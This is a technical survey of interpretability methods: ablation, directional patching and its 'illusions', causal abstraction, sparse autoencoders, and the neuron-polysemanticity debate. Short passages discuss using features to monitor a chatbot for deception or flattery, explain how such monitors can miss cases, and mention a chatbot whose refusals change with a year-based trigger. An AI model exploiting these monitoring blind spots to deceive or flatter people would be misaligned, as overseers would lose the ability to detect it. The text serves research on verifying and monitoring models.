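Total effects can also be small because, even in an undamaged model, a layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer added. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream in ordinary runs and found this tendency in five of seven families of open models, including Llama 3 and Gemma. The average cosine similarity was about −0.2, so if the two contributions are equally large, the second cancels about a fifth of the first.

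Patrawala and colleagues also changed the size of one layer's contribution and found that the next layer's correction changed with it. Ablating a layer should therefore remove some of the cancellation that normally follows, which makes the total effect of the ablation smaller even if the model has no backup. This can't explain the backup heads in GPT-2, because GPT-2 was one of the two model families that didn't show this pattern.

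A component can have a role even if ablating it changes nothing, because other components can compensate for its loss. Ablation is still informative, since this compensation is usually incomplete. But McGrath and colleagues warn that more important components are more likely to have backups, so ranking components by the damage their removal causes can put them in the wrong order.

### A patch that opens a new path

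Copying a whole layer moves every feature in it at once. To find a single feature, researchers often patch only one direction in the space of activations. If *v* is a direction of length 1, the patched activations are

patched = base + (*v* · source − *v* · base)*v*

Patching along a direction *v* replaces the base run's value along *v* with the source run's and leaves every other direction unchanged. Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds *v* by training it until the patch has the desired effect on the output. The premise is that a direction with that effect must be the one the model uses.

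*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how an intervention can fail to isolate the mechanism. In a simple example, a layer has two activations. The first is 1 or −1 depending on the property of interest, but has no connection to the output. The second is connected to the output but is always 0. The layer therefore plays no part in how the model normally uses the property, which reaches the output by another route.

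Now patch from the source (−1, 0) into the base (1, 0) along *v* = (1, 1)/√2. The source's value along *v* is −1/√2 and the base's is 1/√2, a difference of −√2. Multiplying this by *v* gives (−1, −1), so the patched activations are

(1, 0) + (−1, −1) = (0, −1)

The second activation is now −1, and the output changes. The patch combined the first activation's difference between the two inputs with the second activation's connection to the output. In a normal run, neither activation has both. Patching along either one alone would not change the output, and neither would copying the whole layer, because the second activation is also 0 in the source.

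Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, on the task with Mary and John. They patched between prompts that differed only in which name came first, aiming to make the model answer "John". They measured the percentage of the correct name's logit lead over the wrong name that each patch removed. A value above 100% means that the wrong name is ahead on average. They used DAS to find two directions, one in the residual stream and one in a feed-forward layer that Wang and colleagues had found unimportant.

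| Patch | Lead removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward layer: direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole feed-forward layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream: direction found by DAS | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

Removing the part of the feed-forward direction that can't reach the output eliminated most of the direction's effect. In the residual stream, the disconnected part is the part that can't reach the heads that copy the name, and removing it made little difference.

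The feed-forward layer can contain many such misleading directions. It has 3,072 activations but passes on only 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of its dimensions have no effect on the layer's output. Makelov and colleagues even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random ones.

The same mechanism could explain why edits work in layers where tracing finds no fact. In a larger GPT-2 model, Makelov and colleagues closely approximated ROME's edits with interventions on a single direction in layers 20 to 35. After they removed the disconnected part of each direction, the interventions barely changed the new answer's probability. An edit can therefore create a path to the new answer in a layer that played no part in producing the old one.

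### Whether the new path is an illusion

Some of the people who developed DAS disagreed with this interpretation. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) say that what Makelov et al. call illusions are facts about how networks represent information. They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that the next layer ignores, so a good explanation may include such directions, and removing them isn't a fair test.

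Their main example is a tiny network that Makelov and colleagues had used. Its input *x* produces three activations, (*x*, 0, *x*), and its output is twice the second plus the third, which equals *x*. The third activation seems to carry the signal. If we patch it from a run with *x* = 5 into a run with *x* = 1, the activations become (1, 0, 5) and the output is 5. If we instead patch along the direction (1, 1, 0), the activations become (3, 2, 1) and the output is again 5, even though the third activation is still 1.

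Wu and colleagues removed the disconnected part of the third activation's direction and calculated that the patch then gives an output of only 1.8, which would make the obviously correct direction an illusion by Makelov and colleagues' own test. But they used a direction shorter than 1, and the patching formula requires a length of exactly 1. The output depends only on the direction (0, 2, 1). Patching along that direction with length 1 gives (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5, so the correct direction passes the test.

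Unfortunately, so does the misleading direction. Since the output depends on a single direction, removing the disconnected part of either candidate leaves that same direction. Wu and colleagues are therefore right that the test can't separate good from bad directions in this network, though not for the reason they give. The test is more likely to separate them in GPT-2, where the feed-forward layer passes on 768 numbers instead of one, and it gave very different results there for the two directions in the table.

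They also argue that a patch that flips only 4.2% of answers does not identify anything. Makelov and colleagues' other measure, the share of the right answer's lead that the patch removes, can exaggerate an effect. For example, lowering a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes about half of the lead without changing the answer. But on this task the right name normally led by about 3.5 logits, or odds of 33 to 1. Removing 46.7% of that lead reduces the odds to about 6 to 1, which is a real change for one direction in one layer.

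Wu and colleagues' objection to a second experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so the direction might only force one particular answer. The experiment with names doesn't have this problem, because they tested the direction on new names, objects and sentence templates.

Part of the remaining dispute is about how to describe the layer. In the two-activation example, patching along (1, −1)/√2 gives (0, 1) and moves the output the opposite way from the first patch. One could therefore say that the layer contains two signals about the property that normally cancel. Makelov and colleagues accept this possibility but think it unlikely that so many layers contain signals that cancel almost perfectly. Their result with random weights supports them, since training can't have put a useful signal into random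 weights. Their view also assumes that attention heads and feed-forward layers are the right parts to divide a model into, because redrawing the boundaries can make a misleading direction look like the correct one.

A successful patch along a trained direction doesn't establish that the model normally uses that direction. Researchers disagree about how often trained directions give misleading results in practice, and about whether "illusion" is the right word for the problem.

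### When several mechanisms fit

Even a perfect patching result may fit more than one explanation. In one small XOR network, Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that passed the same test perfectly. More inputs couldn't have separated them, because the researchers had already used every input the task has.

Using different kinds of intervention narrows the choice. Joshi and colleagues recommend patching in both directions. Restoring a part in a corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient for the behaviour, and corrupting it in a clean run tests whether it is necessary. The units max(*A*, *B*) and min(*A*, *B*) show why both directions are useful. Again, *A* = 5 and *B* = 4, and corrupting an input sets it to 0.

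| Unit | Clean output | Only *A* restored | Only *A* corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| max(*A*, *B*) | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| min(*A*, *B*) | 4 | 0 | 0 |

In the first unit, *A* is sufficient for the full output but mostly unnecessary, and in the second it is necessary but not sufficient. A researcher who ran only one of the two experiments could badly misjudge the role of *A*.

Joshi and colleagues argue that even a successful patch doesn't show that a part is *the* mechanism. They put necessity on their counterfactual rung and say that showing it requires a model of what stays fixed. This seems too strict for claims about activations because, as McGrath and colleagues point out, researchers know a network's entire computation and can rerun the same input with any change they like. Claims about a concept such as honesty are harder to support, because researchers must show that changing the activations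 changed honesty and nothing else. Lee and colleagues note that several distinct features can appear to control the same behaviour, with no principled way to say which is the real cause.

Some researchers go beyond listing a network's parts and test whether it carries out a particular algorithm, an approach called causal abstraction. They choose a mapping from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables, change a variable in the algorithm, make the corresponding change in the network, and check whether the two outputs agree. The strength of this evidence depends on how tightly they restrict the mapping. In 2025, Sutter and colleagues used unrestricted mappings to fit algorithms even to networks with random weights.

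Suppose every input produces distinct activations, and the later layers can produce any answer if they receive the right ones. A flexible enough mapping can then work like a look-up table. It identifies the input from the activations, finds the answer the algorithm would give after the intervention, and supplies activations that lead to that answer. This gives a perfect score even though the algorithm is in the mapping rather than the model. The large probes that memorised random labels had the same fault.

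### Controls and what they leave open

Suppose a team claims that six attention heads make a chatbot refuse dangerous requests. It ablated the heads, and refusals fell.

The team should first repeat the experiment with zero, mean and resample ablation. If refusals fall only with zero ablation, the drop may be due more to the unusual activations that zeros produce than to the loss of the heads. The team can also hold the final divisor at its normal value, which removes the effect of rescaling. Agreement between the ablations is reassuring, but they could all trigger the same backup heads, so none shows how much the six heads contribute in normal use. Measuring the heads' direct effects would help estimate that contribution.

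Joint ablations can expose backups and signals that no single head carries. When Wu and colleagues looked for the position of the names in GPT-2's heads, patching any one head in the key layer flipped none of the answers, and patching the two most important heads together flipped fewer than 20%. Patching the attention layer's whole output flipped about 48%. But the number of combinations grows quickly. A model with only 100 heads has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. Removing many heads at once may also break the model in ways unrelated to refusals, so the team should compare the results with those from removing random groups of the same size.

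A team that trains a direction or a mapping should keep it simple and run the same search on a network with random weights. A simple mapping has fewer ways to supply the answer itself, but it can miss a mechanism that doesn't fit its form. Simplicity also isn't enough, because Makelov and colleagues found their misleading directions with the simplest mapping, a single line. They recommend searching in the residual stream, because every update to a word's activations passes through it, so none can bypass the patch. They also checked which components wrote to the direction they found there and which read from it, instead of relying only on the final output.

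Finally, the team should test on requests it didn't use to choose the heads, with new topics and wording. This catches a mechanism that works only for the original examples. It doesn't catch a patch that opens a new path, because the path can work as well on new examples, as the feed-forward direction did. The test also covers only conditions the team thought to include. For example, if the chatbot stops refusing when the prompt gives the year as 2024, that change may not involve the six heads, even if they explain every refusal in the test set.

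## Checking that the learned features are the model's own units

Researchers must decide what counts as a part of a network before they can test one by intervening on it. Many switched from using neurons as the parts to using the features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which brought new assumptions.

### Naming a neuron after its top examples

Naming a neuron after its top examples, the inputs that activate it most, works only if the top examples from other datasets fit the same name. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) tested this on neuron 221 in BERT's last layer. The top examples from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia began with dates and described historical events. Those from a collection of novels described characters taking out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie. Anyone who had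 used only one of these datasets would have given the neuron a clear but wrong description.

Bolukbasi and colleagues then looked at more neurons, using four datasets. Annotators saw ten sentences at a time and didn't know whether these were top examples or random picks.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets where both annotators saw a pattern |
|---|---|
| Top examples for a neuron | 20 of 25 (80%) |
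| Top examples for a random direction | 27 of 33 (82%) |
| Random sentences | 4 of 29 (14%) |

Across the four datasets, a neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average. This is partly because BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, and each dataset occupies its own region of activation space. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore tend to resemble each other, whether or not the model uses that direction, and they differ from one dataset to another.

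The result for random directions is weaker evidence against neurons than it seems. The "neurons" tested were the 768 coordinates of BERT's output, and the network doesn't apply a separate nonlinear function to each of them, so there was little reason to expect them to beat other directions. The experiment does show that naming a unit after its top examples in one dataset is unreliable, but it doesn't show that directions are meaningless. For about 2% of the neuron–word pairs that Bolukbasi and colleagues checked, the word's frequency changed steadily along the neuron's direction in all four datasets, which would almost never happen by chance.

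### How a sparse autoencoder works

If a network stores its features in superposition, single neurons will respond to mixtures of features. Bricken and colleagues built on a 2022 study of toy networks by Elhage and colleagues, which showed that training can produce superposition when the useful features are sparse, meaning that each is present in few inputs. Features that rarely occur together can have overlapping directions without interfering much with each other. The study didn't establish that superposition explains the mixed neurons in real models, but it gave researchers a reason to look for more directions than there are neurons.

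An SAE has two layers. The encoder turns an activation vector *x* into feature activations *f*₁, *f*₂ and so on, most of which should be zero:

*f*ᵢ = ReLU(*w*ᵢ · *x* + *c*ᵢ)

The decoder gives each feature a direction *d*ᵢ and adds them up to rebuild the activations:

*x̂* = *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

Training adjusts both layers to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over many inputs:

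loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ*(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …), where each *d*ᵢ has length 1

The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second penalizes feature activations, and *λ* sets how much sparsity matters compared with accuracy.

For the XOR network, two lists of directions rebuild the hidden activations exactly, and the penalty would make an SAE favour the list with (1, 0) and (2, 1). To rebuild (2, 1) with that list, the feature activations add up to √5, or about 2.24. With the other list, (1, 0) and (1, 1), they add up to 1 + √2, or about 2.41.

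Bricken and colleagues found a feature for Arabic script in their list of 4,096. Arabic made up 0.13% of the tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data, but 81% of the tokens on which this feature was active and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. No single neuron had a similar pattern. Removing the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic text.

They also had a team member score neurons and features without knowing which were which, using text from the whole range of activation strengths rather than only the top examples. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the scorer couldn't form a hypothesis about it. The median feature scored 12, where anything above 8 counted as quite interpretable.

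In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's production models. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

One feature was active on bugs in code, including misspelt variable names and division by zero, but not on spelling mistakes in English prose. When the researchers forced it to a high value on correct code, the model produced an error message. When they forced it to a large negative value on code with a misspelt variable, the model gave the answer the corrected code would have given. These results are hard to explain if the feature is only a pattern in the data that the model does not use.

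### The premises that came with the features

Features can affect behaviour without being the model's basic units. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that there is an idealised set of features that an SAE would find if it could learn an unlimited number of them. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). People who treat an SAE's features as the model's own units assume that the set has all three properties. They often also assume that the features describe the layer faithfully if the reconstruction error is low.

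Templeton and colleagues, who built the SAEs, were more careful. They say they have no ground truth to aim for and that the loss is only a proxy for interpretability. They think it quite likely that they are orders of magnitude short of finding all the features, and that finding them in every layer with existing methods would take much more compute than training the model did.

### Features that merge and features with gaps

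Leask and colleagues use shapes and colours to explain why a longer list may not contain more basic features. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A short list could have six features, one for each colour and each shape, and any input would activate two of them. A longer list could have nine features, one for each combination, such as "blue square", and any input would activate only one.

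This merging lowers the penalty. If "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions, a blue square has activations (1, 1). Reconstructing it from separate features gives a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2, while a merged feature gives √2, or about 1.41. Both reconstructions are perfect, so training will favour the merged feature if the SAE has room for one, even if the network handles colour and shape separately.

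To look for merged features in real models, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the directions that the first one had learned. This "meta-SAE" split a feature for Einstein into features for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. Many of these parts were similar to features in smaller SAEs. This is good evidence that features in the larger SAE can be divided further, but it doesn't show that the parts are the model's own units. A meta-SAE has its own sparsity penalty, and a network could use "Einstein" as a single unit even if the direction for "Einstein" is close to a sum of others.

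The same saving can leave gaps in a feature, a problem called feature absorption. Suppose one feature means "starts with L" and another means "lion". The SAE would need both for the word "lion", unless the "lion" feature also carries the first-letter information. In that case, the "starts with L" feature can stay at zero, so it seems to detect words that start with L but misses "lion".

*A is for Absorption* (2024) studied first-letter features in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. It first tested whether several features shared one letter, using probes limited to the best one, two or more features. Adding a second feature made the probe much better at identifying words starting with L, but hardly helped for N. The paper then found that absorption was more common in SAEs with longer lists of features and in those with fewer active features, the two changes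 people usually make to try to get more specific features.

Absorption is a serious problem for monitoring because a feature for deception could fail to activate on a common type of deception that has its own feature. Looking only at text where the feature is active will never reveal these misses. Templeton and colleagues mainly tested whether a concept was present when its feature was active. They say it was harder to measure how reliably a feature activates when its concept is present.

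### Adding features from a longer list

Leask and colleagues also tested whether an SAE's list of features is complete by moving features from a larger SAE into a smaller one, a method they call stitching. If the smaller SAE already rebuilds a component of size 1 correctly, adding another copy makes its size 2, so the error rises. If the component was missing, adding it lowers the error. They call features that reduce the error "novel" and the others "reconstruction" features, which can replace similar ones in the smaller SAE.

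They used eight SAEs for one layer of GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 features, and two for a Gemma 2 model. Testing every combination would have taken too long, so they sorted features by how similar their directions were to those in the smaller SAE. For GPT-2, they counted a feature as novel if its highest cosine similarity to any feature in the smaller SAE was below 0.7. They moved step by step from 768 features to 12,288. On average, adding novel features and swapping the others both reduced the error.

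The number of novel features depends on the cutoff, which Leask and colleagues chose after exploring the data and set at 0.4 for Gemma. But the existence of such features means that the smaller lists missed information. This counts against Bricken and colleagues' picture, in which a short list contains roughly the same information as the ideal one, only less precisely. Merging counts against the other part of their picture, that longer lists simply get closer to the ideal. Even SAEs of the same size can learn different features from the same data if their random starting values differ.

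The premise that a standard SAE finds a unique, complete and atomic list of features is therefore false. Whether such a list exists is still an open question. Leask and colleagues are unsure, and suggest either looking for other methods of finding one or choosing the SAE size that works best for the task.

### Good reconstruction without the right features

The best way to test whether reconstruction error is informative about the features is to use data whose features are known. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated artificial 100-dimensional activations by adding random combinations of 3,200 known directions, with 20 active on average. They gave each SAE the correct total number of features and the correct number of active features.

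When every feature was equally common, three of the four types of SAE explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the true directions. One found 3 out of 3,200, counting a match as a cosine similarity above 0.8. The fourth type, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of features active on every input instead of using a penalty, found 99.9%. In a more realistic version with some features much rarer than others, all four types explained about 71% of the variance. TopK found 43% of the features and the others found 7% to 9%, nearly all of them the most common ones.

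This shows that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that an SAE has found the right features, but not what share of a real model's features an SAE finds. Korznikov and colleagues argue that realistic data would only make the problem harder, but their artificial data was unusually crowded, with one active feature for every 5 dimensions. Their own SAEs for a Gemma model had one active feature for every 7 to 29. Still, the bias towards common features is worrying for safety, since the behaviours that developers most want to catch may be rare.

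### Interpretable features in random networks

Another common argument is that features must be real because people can interpret them. Since an SAE can have millions of features, language models do most of the interpreting. A model describes a feature from examples, then that model or another uses the description to predict where else the feature is active. More accurate predictions give the feature a higher score.

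Heap, Lawson and colleagues ran this test on Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, 2025). They trained SAEs on the normal models and on versions with random weights. The scores were similar in many settings, especially for the larger models. As a control, they also gave each word a new random embedding every time it appeared, so that the network couldn't recognise it, and scores fell close to chance.

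A likely explanation is that a random network still carries information about which word it received, and "active on the word *nature*" is an easy feature to describe. Heap and colleagues found some support for this by measuring how many different tokens activated each feature. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, while in random models most features at every layer responded to only one or a few.

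So the features of trained and random networks did differ, but the average score didn't show it. Bricken and colleagues had tried a similar control in 2023 by shuffling their small model's weights. They also found many features for single tokens and couldn't make much sense of the rest. Their interpretability scores did distinguish the trained model from the shuffled one, which fits with Heap and colleagues' finding that the gap was larger in small models. It would therefore have been wrong to use the small-model result to justify the scores in large models.

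### SAEs that hardly learn

Korznikov and colleagues also used real activations from Gemma, but restricted what the SAE could learn. In one version they fixed the feature directions at random values, and in another they fixed the encoder, which determines when each feature is active. In a third, each direction could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

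| SAE | Variance explained | Editing score |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near their random start | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.58 | 0.57–0.62 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The two columns come from different types of SAE. The editing score measures whether changing features can alter one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others, such as the language people speak there.

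Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their random baselines match fully trained SAEs. For reconstruction and editing, this is true mainly of the baseline whose directions could move, and the versions with fixed random parts did clearly worse. The movable baseline is much less random than it sounds. The activations have 2,304 dimensions, and among 73,728 random directions in that space, the one closest to any given feature will typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.09 with it. Moving a direction as far as the rule allows could raise this to about 0.67. This baseline may therefore have learned a good deal about the features while staying "near" its starting point.

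Their criticism holds up better for other tests. In one comparison, a probe that could use only one feature to recognise a concept, such as the topic of a news story, reached an accuracy of 0.70 with both the fully trained SAE and the one with fixed random directions. Among tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by luck, so a high score on such a test is weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's features. Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticising the tests, not SAEs as a whole.

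### Comparing SAEs with simpler methods

Someone who needs a tool might not care whether its features are the model's own units, as long as it works better than the alternatives. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) used 210 open-ended prompts to compare ways of steering four language models towards a topic. For example, increasing a feature for Paris should make the model mention Paris.

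The logit lens generally did best on simple topics. It takes the matrix that turns the model's final activations into token scores and applies it to an earlier layer's activations, so it needs no extra training. The topics favoured the logit lens because its features are single tokens, and it would be harder to find a token for an abstract idea such as "an error in code". Bhalla and colleagues think SAEs did worse partly because the labels on their features were often wrong. All the methods that changed activations tended to make the text less coherent, and asking for the topic in the prompt worked better.

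Templeton and colleagues got a more favourable result for SAEs. They made simple probes by subtracting the activations on examples without a concept from those on examples with it. They couldn't interpret any of the resulting directions, and most failed to steer the model as expected, even where an SAE feature had worked. But they used only the one or few examples they had needed to find the SAE feature, and a probe trained on thousands would be a much stronger baseline. They acknowledge that the result may not extend to other settings.

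SAEs also did poorly in other comparisons in 2025. Korznikov and colleagues cite Kantamneni and colleagues as evidence that SAEs generalise poorly across tasks. In March, a Google DeepMind team also reported negative results on downstream tasks, the practical jobs SAEs were supposed to help with. It is therefore hard to claim that SAE features are generally better tools than simpler methods, although they may be better for particular purposes.

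### Where SAEs can still help

A probe can find only what someone thought to look for. In the Othello experiments, researchers trained the first probes to detect black and white discs, but the model represented each disc as belonging to the current player or the opponent. Templeton and colleagues point out that using an SAE would have avoided this wrong assumption.

An SAE led Bricken and colleagues to a new hypothesis, which they tested separately. Of its three features for base64-encoded data, one responded more to letters and another to digits, but the third had no obvious rule. The researchers guessed that it responded to base64 that encodes ordinary text, and checked by decoding the examples that activated each feature most strongly. Only the third feature's examples contained readable text. This supported the guess without anyone having to assume that the feature was a basic unit.

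SAEs may also help when a team knows what is wrong with a model but has no data to isolate it. Suppose every professor in a classifier's training data is a man and every nurse is a woman. A probe trained on this data can't separate gender from profession. With an SAE, a person can look through the features the classifier relies on and remove those that seem to be about gender. This has worked on a task with short biographies, although deleting gendered words from the text also works well there. Success on a task where no list of words could identify the unwanted cue would be stronger evidence for SAEs.

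An incomplete list with some merged features is good enough for these uses, but not for showing that something is absent. If no known feature for deception is active, the model may still be deceiving someone in a way that the SAE has no feature for.

### Testing a feature before relying on it

Suppose a team finds an SAE feature that is active when a chatbot flatters users, and wants to use it as a monitor. The team should first read examples from several datasets and at all activation levels. It should also collect flattering answers without using the feature, and count how many the feature misses. Those misses can reveal absorption, which doesn't show up in examples where the feature is active.

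The team should next train the same kind of SAE on a copy of the chatbot with random weights, then label and score its features in the same way. If a feature from the random network scores as well as the original, the score may reflect only phrases such as "great question". The team should also test an SAE with fixed random directions on the real chatbot, because a long enough list of random directions may contain a good match by luck.

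The team should then compare the SAE feature fairly with simpler methods. It could train a probe on the same labelled answers it used to choose the feature, and ask another language model to spot flattery from the text alone. It should test all the methods on new topics and new kinds of flattery. If the probe detects flattery best, the team should use it as the monitor, even if the idea came from the SAE.

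Repeating the analysis with a smaller and a larger SAE shows how much the flattery feature depends on the number of features the SAE learns. The feature might split into flattery about writing and flattery about appearance, in which case the monitor should track both. If it disappears or merges with something unrelated, such as politeness, the team shouldn't describe the original feature as the chatbot's own concept of flattery.

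Finally, the team should measure how much of the chatbot's ability the SAE preserves. The usual method is to replace a layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and see how much worse the model gets at predicting text. Bricken and colleagues report that their main SAE preserved 79% of the improvement in prediction that the layer provides over setting its activations to zero. But zeroing a layer can do so much damage that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison.

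A more demanding measure is the cut in training compute that would hurt performance as much as inserting the SAE does. Suppose the chatbot's prediction loss is 2.00, rising to 2.10 with the SAE in place and to 7.00 with the layer set to zero. The SAE recovers 98% of the difference. But prediction loss falls slowly as developers use more compute for training. If loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.05, we would expect a loss of 2.10 from a model trained with 1/1.05²⁰, or about 38%, of the compute. By this measure, the SAE loses the benefit of more than 60% of the training compute. The team should also measure the loss separately on conversations where the chatbot flatters someone, because rare behaviour has little effect on an average over all text.

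## Rechecking the evidence that neurons mix unrelated concepts

Researchers accepted the faults of SAEs partly because they believed neurons were worse. They thought networks pack unrelated concepts into each neuron, so one must replace the neurons with learned features before reading the network. A few published examples convinced much of the field. In October 2026, one of the people who published those examples announced that he had misread them.

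### The cat-and-car neuron and the car-to-dog circuit

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) traced how neurons connect in InceptionV1, an image classifier. Most of its findings were encouraging, such as neurons that detect a circle from curves, a dog's head from eyes, snout, fur and tongue, and a car from wheels and windows. But it also described polysemantic neurons, the most famous of which responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

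One circuit seemed to explain where such neurons come from. In InceptionV1, a car detector fed into a set of neurons for dogs. *Zoom In* presented this as superposition. The network seemed to save space by storing "car" as a combination of dog neurons, from which later neurons could recover it.

Suppose there are three dog neurons, a photograph of a dog sets one of them to 1, and a photograph of a car sets all three to 1. A later neuron could add the three activations and subtract 2, which gives 1 for a car and a negative number for a dog. The network has stored the car and can recover it only if it has this later neuron. Otherwise, the dog neurons simply respond to cars as well.

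Cammarata writes in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that "nothing reads that combination." He found the circuit with Chris Olah in 2019 and now considers it ordinary generalisation and composition. It was the only such circuit in *Zoom In* and the only one he ever saw, and he knows of no other published example. The circuit supported superposition only if one assumed that something reads the combination, which is what would make it superposition. It is hard to prove that nothing does, since a reader could be spread over many neurons, but the burden of proof should have been on the people who claimed that something did.

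Cammarata also reinterprets the cat-and-car neuron as detecting a V shape common to cats and cars, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. This conflicts with *What are polysemantic neurons*, an explainer which reports that researchers generated many images to excite neurons like this one and found only cats and cars. If the neuron detects a V, other objects with the same V should activate it too. The generated images don't quite rule out the V-shape interpretation, because they show what excites a neuron most, and a plain V might excite it less than a cat's face does.

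Even if both examples were mistakes, there is other evidence that neurons mix unrelated concepts. In 2023, researchers described a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. It is harder to think of a shape that those have in common. In the same year, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found that only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons were interpretable by its most generous measure.

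Examples of polysemantic neurons don't by themselves show superposition, because a neuron can be polysemantic without it. For example, a layer with two neurons could represent "cat" as (1, 1) and "car" as (1, −1). Both neurons respond to cats and cars, but the directions are perpendicular and there are no more features than neurons. A comment on *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* suggests another possibility, that a network may use concepts people don't recognise. A direction that tracked entropy might look like a jumble to a researcher who knew little thermodynamics.

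### Retraining the image classifier

In the original InceptionV1, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata blames flaws in the architecture that made the later layers overflow, and weak tools that made them look even messier. He retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with newer improvements designed to help deep networks learn. He reports that 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret.

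Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If networks combine unrelated concepts when they run out of neurons, the smallest versions should have the most mixed neurons. He reports that they instead had neurons for broader concepts. A small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, where a larger network had neurons for specific cars. This is probably the best evidence in the essay, because the two hypotheses predict different results, but someone still has to judge whether a neuron represents one broad concept or a mixture of unrelated ones.

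The retrained network can't show that the old one was interpretable. When Cammarata retrained the original architecture, its deep layers were again hard to interpret. The observation in *Zoom In* therefore still holds for that network, and the dispute is about the cause.

Changing the architecture can also make neurons look cleaner than the network is. Anthropic tried an activation function, SoLU, that was meant to make language models' neurons easier to read. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* discusses the hypothesis that this creates two tiers of features: those that line up with neurons, which dominate the activations whenever they are present, and the rest, which have a large effect only when none of the first tier are present. If so, someone who looked mainly at strong activations would see a clean network and miss the second tier. The same could be true of the retrained classifier.

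### Counting neurons with one job

Cammarata attributes most apparent mixing in language models to what he calls recursive generalisation. During training, a neuron gradually takes on cases related to those it already handles. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Anyone who saw only the finished neuron would think it detected two unrelated things.

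A chain of small steps can connect almost any two concepts, so this explanation needs to be checked against something, such as the neuron's training history. If the neuron had responded to "do it yourself" before it responded to "diy", for example, the proposed chain would be wrong. Even if the history supports the chain, a monitor for home repairs that used this neuron would still give false alarms on stray pairs of letters.

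Each neuron has two poles, one for positive activation and one for negative. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. If 10% of poles fail this one-job test, between 10% and 20% of neurons have at least one failing pole. A neuron whose poles both pass may still have two different jobs, one for each sign.

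Even one pole can combine two situations. Neurons in recent language models typically have two inputs, a gate *g* and a second input *u*, and their activation is

activation = SiLU(*g*) × *u*, where SiLU(*g*) = *g*/(1 + e^(−*g*))

| *g* | *u* | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 5.28 |
| −2 | −3 | 0.72 |
| 2 | −3 | −5.28 |
| −2 | 3 | −0.72 |

The first two rows belong to the same pole, although both inputs change sign between them. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) reports that the four sign combinations sometimes have quite different functions.

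Cammarata acknowledges in a footnote that the 90% depends on what counts as "one thing" and on how weak an activation must be to be ignored. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Counting only strong activations in smaller samples, he puts the share of poles that aren't arbitrary mixtures at about 97%. He considers a single score unimportant and kept one because early reviewers wanted a rough number, but readers will remember it. It also can't be compared directly with the 1.7% from 2023, because the models, the tools and the unit being counted have all changed.

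### What the November measurements show

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) followed the essay with measurements on another open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Cammarata is one of the paper's five authors, who all list Goodfire, an AI startup, as their affiliation. The model is a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of many groups of neurons. When the researchers ablated the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen groups for each token, the model's prediction loss rose by 2.9%.

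So the model needs few of these neurons at a time, but that doesn't make the neurons interpretable. A neuron that detected cats in one sentence and cars in another could be among the strongest 7.8% both times. Sparse activity is also compatible with superposition, which depends on features being sparse.

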